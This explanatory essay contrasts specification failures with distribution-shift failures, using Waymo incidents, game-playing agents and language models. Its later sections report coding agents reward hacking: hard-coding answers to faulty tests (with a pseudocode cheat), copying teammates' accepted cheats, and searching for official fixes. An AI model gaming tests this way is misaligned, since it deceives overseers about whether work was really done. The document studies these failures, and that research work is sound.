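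"Safe driving" is hard to specify because traffic laws use words such as "reasonable", and a driver sometimes has to cross a solid line to get past a broken-down lorry. Engineers fill some of the gaps with simulated scenes. For example, a child runs out from behind a parked van, and the car passes the test if it stops in time. Trying five values for each of six quantities, such as the speeds of the car and the child, gives 15,625 versions of the scene, far more than anyone could stage on a test track. However, engineers can only simulate variations of a scene that someone has already thought of.

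As a result, the two kinds of failure are harder to separate in a trained system. In ordinary software, a general rule can be correct for an input that nobody considered. For example, the requirement for a true count of coins still applied on the zoo's record day. But if a driving model's examples and scenes include no overturned lorries, that situation is missing from both the specification and the tests.

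### The conditions a car is meant for

Engineers cannot prepare a car for every situation, so they limit where and when it drives. Its operational design domain is the conditions in which it is meant to drive, including the roads, speeds, weather and times of day. Waymo describes its system as Level 4 on the industry's scale of automation. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board, defines a Level 4 car as one that does all the driving without human intervention, but only in restricted areas or conditions, and that must be able to stop safely if something fails.

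Waymo's first California permit for testing without a safety driver, for example, covered city streets, rural roads and highways with speed limits of up to 65 miles per hour, by day and night, according to Automotive Fleet's *California Approves Waymo's Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (2018).

In Zave and Jackson's terms, the domain is a list of environment assumptions, and the company can make many of them true by keeping its cars away from places where they are false. It can also respond quickly to a newly discovered problem by restricting where and when its cars drive. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), Waymo reported that on faster roads its cars might detect a flooded lane and slow down without stopping. Waymo had no final fix, but NHTSA recorded that it had tightened its weather limits and updated its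 maps by 20 April.

Restricting a driverless car to certain roads and weather does not exclude every unusual situation. A traffic signal can lose power on any permitted street. Conditions can also change during a trip, and the car must then find somewhere safe to stop.

### A pedestrian outside the crosswalk

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night and away from any crosswalk. The NTSB found that Uber had not designed the system to account for pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks. The sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software classified her variously as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, so it did not recognise that she was crossing.

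At 44 miles per hour, a car travels about 110 metres in 5.6 seconds, and with hard braking it can stop in about 30 metres. But the software did not detect the danger of a collision until 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber's engineers had also programmed a one-second delay before emergency action, to keep false alarms from causing sudden stops.

The NTSB found that the probable cause of the Uber crash was the safety driver looking at a phone instead of watching the road. It also criticised Uber's safety procedures. If the software had been required to handle people crossing the road anywhere, engineers would have had a reason to test for it. Waymo's incidents are harder to diagnose because the company had planned to some extent for the situations involved.

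### A power cut and a queue for help

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 30% of San Francisco. Waymo's software treats a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes requests confirmation from a remote worker before it proceeds. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. According to a Waymo director's testimony to city supervisors, reported by The Voice of San Francisco, the cars handled the outage early on, but by evening the confirmation requests were overloading the remote staff.

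The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) counts more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, cites Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of two minutes or more. These are different measures, since one car can stop several times. People had to retrieve cars manually at least 63 times. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters responding to two fires, one of them at the substation.

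A small increase in demand can overwhelm a system like this. Suppose that 50 workers each answer two requests a minute, so the team can handle 100. At 90 requests a minute, it keeps up. At 120, the backlog grows by 20 a minute, and after an hour there are 1,200 unanswered requests and a new one takes 12 minutes to reach a worker. (These figures are invented, because Waymo declined to disclose the ratio of remote operators to cars.)

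Cars normally need help at different times, so a small team can serve a large fleet. The power cut gave many cars the same problem at once, much as one overflow stopped both of Ariane 5's guidance units. The stalled cars also blocked one another. Stanford CIS noted that clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car as independent.

Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution during its early deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages. It responded to the December failure by giving the cars information about regional power cuts, so that they could cross junctions without working traffic lights more decisively. This should shorten the queue of requests, but it leaves more decisions to the software.

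### Two rules at a school bus

Texas law requires drivers to stop and remain stopped for a school bus that is displaying its stop signals. This rule is easy to write down, unlike a definition of "pedestrian", but Waymo's cars broke it. The company explains why in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

The software already had features to keep the cars from getting in the way of priority vehicles, including buses. In mid-September 2025, Waymo widely deployed a new version that predicted other road users' behaviour differently. With these predictions, the software sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking it. The effect was as if the program contained these two rules:

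```
if a school bus has flashing red lights or an extended stop arm:
    stay stopped
if this car may be blocking a priority vehicle:
    move on                   # could override the first rule
```

A change elsewhere in the software made existing features for priority vehicles take effect in the wrong place. Cloudflare's database query went wrong in a similar way. Waymo's monitoring recorded the first known case on 22 September, and engineers found the cause in October after such events became more frequent. They installed a fix on all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the fault, but no collisions.

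The fix did not end the violations. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a remote worker the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker, in Michigan, replied "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. Kroll and Berzins warn that people who supervise automated systems are often ineffective, partly because their attention fades and they come to depend on the automation. The NTSB's preliminary account, published in March while the agency was still investigating the cause, does not establish whether that happened here.

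In November 2026, NHTSA began examining whether the 2025 fix was adequate. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents occurred after Waymo finished installing it. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports that schools in Austin had recorded 19 violations and schools in Atlanta six, while Waymo said it had received no school-bus citations since March. The lack of citations is encouraging, but a violation can lead to a citation only if someone notices and reports it.

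### Closed lanes on the freeway

Waymo began opening freeway rides to the public in November 2025. In April 2026, its cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix six times. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones of a lane closure, according to The Washington Times (2026). Waymo paused its freeway rides and recalled 3,871 vehicles.

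In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo attributes the problem to giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone." Waymo began updating the software on 16 June. Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* reports that the company resumed freeway rides in Phoenix on 29 July, with other cities to follow.

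The problem returned in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) counts eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. In one case, three cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. In another, a car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* dates these two events to 5 and 6 November, but KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* places both in the following week.

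California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. The department said the cars had repeatedly entered construction zones and that earlier corrective measures had failed to stop this. Waymo then suspended freeway rides everywhere and filed a recall covering 4,488 vehicles. At the end of November it still had no final remedy, so it had again narrowed the cars' operational design domain. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents.

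### Hazards without a malfunction

Waymo's explanations of these incidents do not involve a broken sensor or a failed processor. The car industry's standard for hazards caused by malfunctioning electronics is ISO 26262. A separate standard on the "safety of the intended functionality", ISO 21448, was published in 2022 and covers hazards that arise without a malfunction.

ISO 21448 distinguishes two kinds of weakness. An insufficiency of specification is a gap or mistake in what engineers specified, such as Uber's failure to consider pedestrians outside crosswalks. A performance insufficiency is a limit on what the system can do, such as a camera's poor view when facing a low sun. Either can remain harmless until a particular circumstance on the road, called a triggering condition, leads to dangerous behaviour. In Tempe, the triggering condition was a woman pushing a bicycle across the road.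 A triggering condition resembles what Avizienis and colleagues call an activation pattern, the input that triggers a dormant fault.

A second recall that Waymo filed in November shows how specific a triggering condition can be. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that a Waymo car was following a police officer's directions at a junction when something temporarily obstructed the officer, and a collision followed. An engineer could test a car's response to hand signals many times without testing what it does when the officer is hidden partway through.

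The standard divides driving scenarios into four areas, according to whether they are hazardous and whether engineers know about them:

| | Known | Unknown |
|---|---|---|
| **Not hazardous** | Area 1: a car crosses at a single dark signal | Area 4: a car would safely pass a loose camel, but nobody has considered one |
| **Hazardous** | Area 2: closed freeway lanes, after the spring incidents | Area 3: the school-bus fault, before anyone noticed it |

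For known hazardous scenarios (area 2), engineers change the software or restrict the conditions in which the car drives itself, then retest those scenarios to show that the remaining risk is acceptably low. Unknown hazardous scenarios (area 3) are harder because engineers first have to find them. They can analyse the limits of each sensor, simulate random combinations of conditions, drive long distances on varied roads, and monitor the cars after release. Once they find a hazardous scenario, it moves into area 2.

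Engineers cannot count the unknown hazardous scenarios (area 3), but they can estimate how often cars will meet something new by using a method devised by Alan Turing and I. J. Good. If m kinds of event appear exactly once among n recorded events, the probability that the next event is of a new kind is roughly m/n. If 40 kinds appear exactly once in 100,000 events, about one event in 2,500 will be of a new kind. The estimate includes new but harmless events (area 4), and it assumes that future driving will resemble the recorded driving.

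A software update can also add unknown hazardous scenarios (area 3). An update to Waymo's prediction software made some school-bus encounters hazardous without the company knowing. The problem had not appeared with the earlier software. Engineers therefore need to repeat old tests with each release, including tests of features they have not changed.

### What 82% fewer injury crashes can show

Waymo's safety record looks very good by another measure. Over the miles its cars have driven with no human driver, the company reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human-driven vehicles, according to Potter. This is substantial evidence about the total number of injuries on the kinds of road where the cars have driven. But the overall rate is an average that weights each situation by its share of the miles, much as the failure formula in the first section weights inputs. A rare situation can therefore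 be very dangerous and still hardly affect the rate. The following invented figures show how this could happen over the same number of miles:

| Injury crashes | Human drivers | Driverless cars |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary driving | 995 | 150 |
| Closed lanes | 5 | 30 |
| Total | 1,000 | 180 |

The driverless cars have 82% fewer injury crashes overall, but they could have six times as many in closed lanes. They could equally have fewer there, and the average alone isn't enough to tell which is true. As with NATS's 15 million flight plans, a long record is little evidence about situations that rarely occur in it. Closed freeway lanes are probably one such situation, because the company had offered public freeway rides for only about six months before the May pause.

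The comparison also leaves out some kinds of harm. The number of injury crashes excludes incidents in which cars passed school buses or entered closed lanes without hitting anyone. It also excludes the 40-minute ambulance delay, even if the delay made a patient's condition worse.

The average helps a city decide whether driverless cars reduce injuries overall. A regulator deciding whether road workers are safe needs a narrower measure, such as how many closed lanes the cars enter per thousand they encounter, compared with human drivers. The California ban is consistent with the 82% figure, because a car can be much safer than a human driver in general and still unacceptable in one situation.

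### Was the input anticipated, and was the specification right?

Uber's design did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, so the failure was both a specification failure and a distributional one. The missing case was easy to foresee, since people cross roads this way every day.

Waymo had anticipated dark traffic signals, and treating them as four-way stops was the right rule. But it had not prepared for so many confirmation requests at once, and its procedure did not keep waiting cars from blocking the road. The power-cut failure therefore also appears to be both a distributional failure and a specification failure. There is too little evidence to determine how much of it came from the software and how much from a shortage of staff. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that Waymo gave state regulators few details in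 January. In March, Waymo declined to tell city supervisors how long its cars had obstructed traffic.

The school-bus fault involved an anticipated input. The recall report does not show whether Waymo's requirements stated that remaining stopped took precedence over clearing the way. If they did, the fault was an implementation error; otherwise, it was a specification failure. The immediate cause of the January incident was instead a person's wrong answer, and the procedure relied on such answers being right.

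By the autumn, Waymo had anticipated closed freeway lanes, though perhaps not every arrangement of cones and signs. Prioritising the wrong hazard would be a specification failure, while failing to recognise an unfamiliar closure would be a distributional one. Waymo's "and/or" leaves both possibilities open for the spring incidents, and its public explanation of the autumn incidents mentions only "unusual circumstances". Logs showing whether the software recognised each closure before the car entered it would help identify which kind of failure occurred.

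## Trained game-playing agents, a wrong reward and a narrow training set

Waymo's closed-lane incidents could have come from wrong priorities or unfamiliar conditions, and two video game experiments show these causes separately. In a boat-racing game, OpenAI trained a program on a score that was a poor stand-in for winning, and the program learned to circle for points. In a platform game called CoinRun, researchers used the right score but trained their program on too narrow a set of levels, and it learned to run past the coin it was meant to collect.

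Both programs were trained by reinforcement learning. A program, called an agent, tries actions and receives a numerical reward, and the training procedure adjusts the agent to earn more. The designers write no rules for steering or jumping, so their specification is mainly the reward. A mistake in the reward therefore affects everything the agent learns.

### A boat that never finished the race

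Most people who play CoastRunners think the aim is to finish the race quickly and ahead of the other boats. But the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around it. According to OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), the researchers assumed the score would reflect the aim of finishing, and included the game in an internal benchmark for racing.

The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, arriving each time just as they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the course. Its average score was still 20% higher than that of human players.

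To see how circling can win, suppose that a full race passes 60 targets worth 10 points each, for a total of 600. Each circle of the lagoon earns 30, so the agent draws level after 20 circles and gains on the racers with every further one. (These figures are invented.)

Google DeepMind (2020) describes the targets as a shaping reward, which pays an agent for steps on the way to a goal because the goal alone would be hard to learn from. Such payments can change the best strategy unless they are "potential-based". In the simplest case, the designer gives each position s a value Φ(s), such as the distance covered along the course, and pays the agent for the change in value when it moves to a new position s′:

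$$F(s,s') = \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

In that case, a boat that circles back to its starting point gets no net reward, because the losses cancel the gains. But the targets in CoastRunners gave points again on every circle.

OpenAI suggested training agents to imitate human players, or having people rate their attempts. Even a little human feedback might have stopped the circling. OpenAI also suggested inferring a reward from many similar games, but warned that this reward could be faulty too.

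### An agent that ran past the coin

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 automatically generated CoinRun levels for 200 million time steps. The agent starts at the left of each level and must get past enemies and obstacles. Touching the coin earns 10 points and ends the level, and nothing else earns points. In every training level, the coin lay at the far right, next to a wall.

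The researchers then put the coin in random places that the agent could reach. It still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralisation, because the agent's skills carry over to the new levels but its apparent goal is the wrong one. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines the term by the program's behaviour, without assuming that the program represents a goal or desires to reach it.

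The training levels could not distinguish between two strategies:

| Position of the coin | Points for going to the coin | Points for running right |
|---|---|---|
| Right-hand end | 10 | 10 |
| Elsewhere | 10 | 0, unless the agent touches the coin by accident |

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in 2,000 of the 100,000 training levels (2%), the agent became much better at going to the coin, and more random levels helped further. An agent that survives every level would still average at least 9.8 points by running right, compared with 10 for going to the coin. Over a long training run, that small difference was apparently enough to change the agent's behavior.

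Further tests showed how hard it is to identify what an agent has learned. The agent might have been heading for the wall rather than just moving right, so the researchers made the wall passable. The agent went through it all 114 times it got there. Yet the part of the program that estimates future reward gave the highest values to positions beside the wall, so it had learned a different stand-in for the coin than the part that chooses actions.

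A little variety in training is not always enough. In a maze game, the agent learned to go to the top right corner, where the cheese always was. The researchers then trained agents with the cheese placed randomly in a region around that corner, but the agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large. In another maze, they rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, and it usually chose the gem. The training had not shown whether colour or shape mattered, so engineers need some idea of which features to vary.

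*CoinRun* (2023) reports an agent that learned to pursue the coin even though the coin was on the right in every rewarded level. The agent kept learning, without reward, on levels where the coin was elsewhere. This approach could help engineers who can collect examples of new conditions but can't label them, though they would still need to know that conditions have changed.

### Why only the CoinRun agent looked right in training

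Anyone who watched the boat agent could see that it wasn't racing, despite its excellent score. The CoinRun agent scored well and also did what its designers wanted when the coin was at the right-hand end of the level. Neither watching it for longer nor testing it on more levels like these would have revealed the problem.

| | Boat race | CoinRun |
|---|---|---|
| Reward in training | High | High |
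| Behaviour in training | Wrong | Right |
| Reward when the agent does the wrong thing | High | Low |

Engineers can use the last row to diagnose a failure. Langosco and colleagues point out that an agent with a wrong reward still scores well on that reward while misbehaving, whereas an agent with a misgeneralised goal scores badly. An alarm triggered by a fall in reward would catch the CoinRun failure in use, but not the circling boat. The boat's fault was easy to see by watching it, but the same kind of fault is much harder to see when the agent's output is thousands of lines of code.

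### How AI-safety researchers adopted the distinction

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah, Steinhardt, Christiano and colleagues, 2016) separates problems caused by a wrong objective from problems such as distribution shift. Ortega, Everitt and colleagues (2017) at DeepMind made this distinction testable by building a set of small game worlds, each with a reward that the agent receives and a hidden measure of what the designers want. A world poses a specification problem if the two differ, and a robustness problem if they match but the agent can still go wrong.

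In 2018, DeepMind's safety team divided the field into specification, robustness and assurance, as Analytics India Magazine reported. Assurance means being able to monitor and control a system while it runs. DeepMind also distinguished three levels of specification, which Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, define for policymakers. The two games show how they differ:

| Level | Meaning | Boat race | CoinRun |
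|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | What the designers want | Finish quickly, ahead of the others | Collect the coin |
| Design | What they build into the system | Points for hitting targets | Points for touching the coin |
| Revealed | What the system's behaviour amounts to | Hit three targets repeatedly | Run right |

The ideal specification corresponds roughly to Jackson's requirement, and the design specification to the written specification. The boat race has a gap between the ideal and design specifications, while CoinRun has one between the design and revealed specifications. The software-safety researcher Rob Alexander noted in *AI and safety* (2018) that such gaps are not limited to machine learning, or even to software. Mars Polar Lander had a gap between its ideal and design specifications.

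The levels don't always separate the two kinds of failure neatly. Rudner and Toner list unforeseen situations among the reasons a good design specification is hard to write, which classes some distributional failures as specification failures.

### Is all harm after release a distribution shift?

One argument in AI safety is that all harm after release comes from distribution shift. On this view, developers would not release a system that did harm in training, so if it does harm later, something must have changed between training and use.

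The boat race is a counterexample to the first step. The agent circled during training, on the same course and with the same targets, and would have kept circling after release. OpenAI noticed, and the agent was only an experiment, but a company that judged racing agents by their scores alone would have released this one as better than any human player. The argument works only if developers can recognise bad behaviour during training.

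A defender could reply that the agent's behaviour changed, even though the course did not. *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking* (Laidlaw, 2025) supports something like this. It defines reward hacking as pursuing a stand-in reward that works within some range of behaviour but makes the system worse at the true objective outside that range. People who play CoastRunners mostly try to win, so a high score probably does go with a good race when they play, but the agent left that range of behaviour. Laidlaw proposes rewarding a system partly for staying close to the known behaviour, which did better than existing methods in realistic tests.

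This helps explain why the score seemed reasonable, but calling the boat failure distribution shift would obscure that it needs a different fix from the CoinRun failure. Training on more varied levels fixed most of the CoinRun problem. Adding boat courses with the same scoring would still have rewarded the agent for circling wherever the targets reappeared.

### Language models that exploit flawed tests

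Developers now train language models to write programs by rewarding code that passes tests. A faulty test can reward the wrong behavior, as the targets in CoastRunners did, and researchers call exploiting such flaws reward hacking. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) measures it with programming tasks whose tests contradict the task description, so a model can pass only by cheating. Leading models often cheated, and stronger models generally cheated more.

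Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, used these tasks in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. In each problem, one visible test expected a wrong answer. The instructions prohibited writing code for particular test inputs and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. A typical cheat works like this:

```
if input is the one in the faulty test:
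    return the wrong answer that the test expects
otherwise:
    return the correct answer
```

Seven percent of the agents working alone cheated. In a separate experiment, 30 of 68 lone agents cheated because of a single sentence stating that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. In teams, 94% of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted also cheated.

Rejecting the cheats helped less than one might expect. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the team's record still cheated. Most of these results come from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 behaved very differently, reporting the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

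The faulty test is a specification failure, but there was also a distributional failure because putting the agents in a team changed the conditions. A developer who had tested agents only on their own would have expected about 7% of them to cheat. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and every task was a programming problem, so the percentages do not measure how often agents cheat in ordinary work. Vaid recommends accepting code only after it also passes hidden tests.

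Other tests give very different rates. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), they range from 0% for two Claude models to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, warns against pooling such figures because they depend heavily on the task and the actions available to the model. It considers a comparison within one model family more informative. DeepSeek-V3, which had not gone through R1-Zero's reinforcement learning, scored 0.6% on the same kind of test. This suggests that the training contributed to the higher rate, though one pair of models can't establish it.

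Whether stronger models cheat more also depends on the test. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) examined credited answers to hard science questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had used a shortcut to reach 8.2% of its credited answers, compared with 44.1% for the weaker GPT-4.1, the reverse of the ImpossibleBench pattern. A likely explanation is that a strong model can often solve a hard science question honestly, but on an impossible task its extra ability can only help it cheat.

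A model can also keep a habit it learned from a flawed reward. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) gave coding models hard problems in an environment whose designers had closed the usual loopholes. Nearly every model still tried to find the answer instead of working it out, for example by searching a project's history for the official fix. The researchers interpret this as a shortcut learned in training environments that leaked answers. If so, a specification failure in training later became a distributional one, because searching for the answer no longer worked in the new environment.

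### Language models on unfamiliar inputs

The CoinRun problem has a close equivalent in language models. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) trained models on 1,266 multiple-choice maths questions whose correct answer was always option A. The reward was always correct, but a model could earn it either by doing the maths or by always choosing A. The researchers then shuffled the options on 135 new questions.

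Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, chose A 94% of the time and got 31% right, close to the 25% expected from guessing. A version trained on shuffled options got 82% right. Some models worked out the correct number and then chose A, so they could still do the maths. Larger models in the Qwen2.5 family mostly avoided the shortcut, but size alone did not predict which models would fail.

Further training on shuffled questions fixed some models but not others. Some models that improved at maths still favoured A on questions about other subjects. An engineer who tested only maths could therefore miss the habit elsewhere.

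A few examples in a prompt can have a similar effect. Shah and colleagues prompted the language model Gopher with ten algebra problems that each required asking for two unknown values. Given "6 + 2", which has no unknowns, Gopher still responded "What's 6?"

In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) deliberately produced a more extreme case. They built a model that could respond in two styles. One style answered questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, and the other did the opposite. Rewarding correct answers to A questions raised accuracy on them from 40% to 63%, while accuracy on identical questions labelled B fell from 40% to zero. The experiment shows that better results in training can accompany worse results elsewhere, even on the same task, though ordinary models may never behave this way.

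### Can a detailed specification make very capable AI safe?

One response to specification failures is to write much better specifications. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI argued in 2021 that AI developers should adopt the safety practices of other engineering fields. In 2022 he urged them to "actually write a damn specification, even if it's like pulling teeth". He imagined hundreds of pages setting out behaviour and acceptable error rates for each area of use.

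The AI-safety researcher Steven Byrnes replied in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* (2026), using AGI (artificial general intelligence) to mean AI that could do things like found and run a company by itself. Byrnes had worked at an engineering firm whose staff built spacecraft sensors and missile guidance, and they knew exactly what each part had to do and in what conditions. He argued that nobody could write a specification that exact for an AI that runs an innovative company, because its value would lie in doing things nobody had thought of. In 1994, for example, no specification for Amazon could have covered cloud computing.

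Byrnes objects to using a list of prohibitions, which seems more practical because it need only cover what the AI must not do. In Byrnes's view, an AI that follows the list literally will find loopholes, however long the list is. An AI that follows the list's intent would need only one line telling it not to do bad things.

The boat race supports the point about loopholes, but the point about following the spirit of instructions is weaker because reasonable people disagree about what counts as bad. A medical chatbot that follows the spirit of its instructions still needs guidance on how much its designers want it to say about drug doses. Writing that guidance takes pages, and testers also need those pages to tell which answers are failures.

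A commenter on Byrnes's post broadly agreed about AGI but pointed out that AI companies already work much as Achiam proposed. A large part of safety work on systems such as ChatGPT is writing a "giant spec" for situations such as requests for medical advice or help with a bioweapon, and the spec grows as the models improve. Another commenter thought current models were relatively easy to align in this way. A third suggested Leveson's STPA, the method described for Mars Polar Lander, because it does not require engineers to specify every action.

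Another commenter proposed making AI very reliable at narrow tasks, and Byrnes replied that distribution shift could undermine that reliability. A car that works 99.99% of the time on a warm, dry indoor track may fail at high speed in cold rain. Companies can safely test an AI only in much milder conditions than a very capable one would face, so they would need to understand it well enough to predict its behaviour beyond the tests. Byrnes considers engineering discipline the bare minimum, but thinks nobody yet knows how to apply it to AGI. He also thinks a useful specification would probably describe the AI's motivation instead of its actions.

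Vaid's experiments offer some evidence on this dispute. Every agent had the same clear, written rule against cheating. Claude Opus 5.5 followed it every time in the tests where a cheat had been accepted, while most GPT-5.6 Luna agents broke it once a teammate's cheat had succeeded. A written rule can work, but this depends on how developers trained the model and on what else is in its input. Achiam has a good case for writing specifications for current systems, though Byrnes is right that a document cannot guarantee that a system will follow it in untested conditions.

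### Was the input anticipated, and was the specification right?

The boat race was a specification failure. OpenAI knew the course and the scoring, and the agent faced no situation in use that it had not faced in training. The researchers did not anticipate the circling, but it was the agent's response to familiar inputs.

The CoinRun agent's failure was distributional. The reward was correct wherever the coin was, but no training level had a coin in the middle. Langosco and colleagues moved the coin deliberately, so they had anticipated the new levels, but they were standing in for designers who had not. If the choice of training examples counts as part of the specification, as Kroll and Berzins suggest for driverless cars and other AI systems, then the specification was also incomplete and the failure was of both kinds. The same applies to the always-A models.

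Vaid's faulty tests were specification failures, even though the written instructions were right, because the test that decided acceptance contradicted them.
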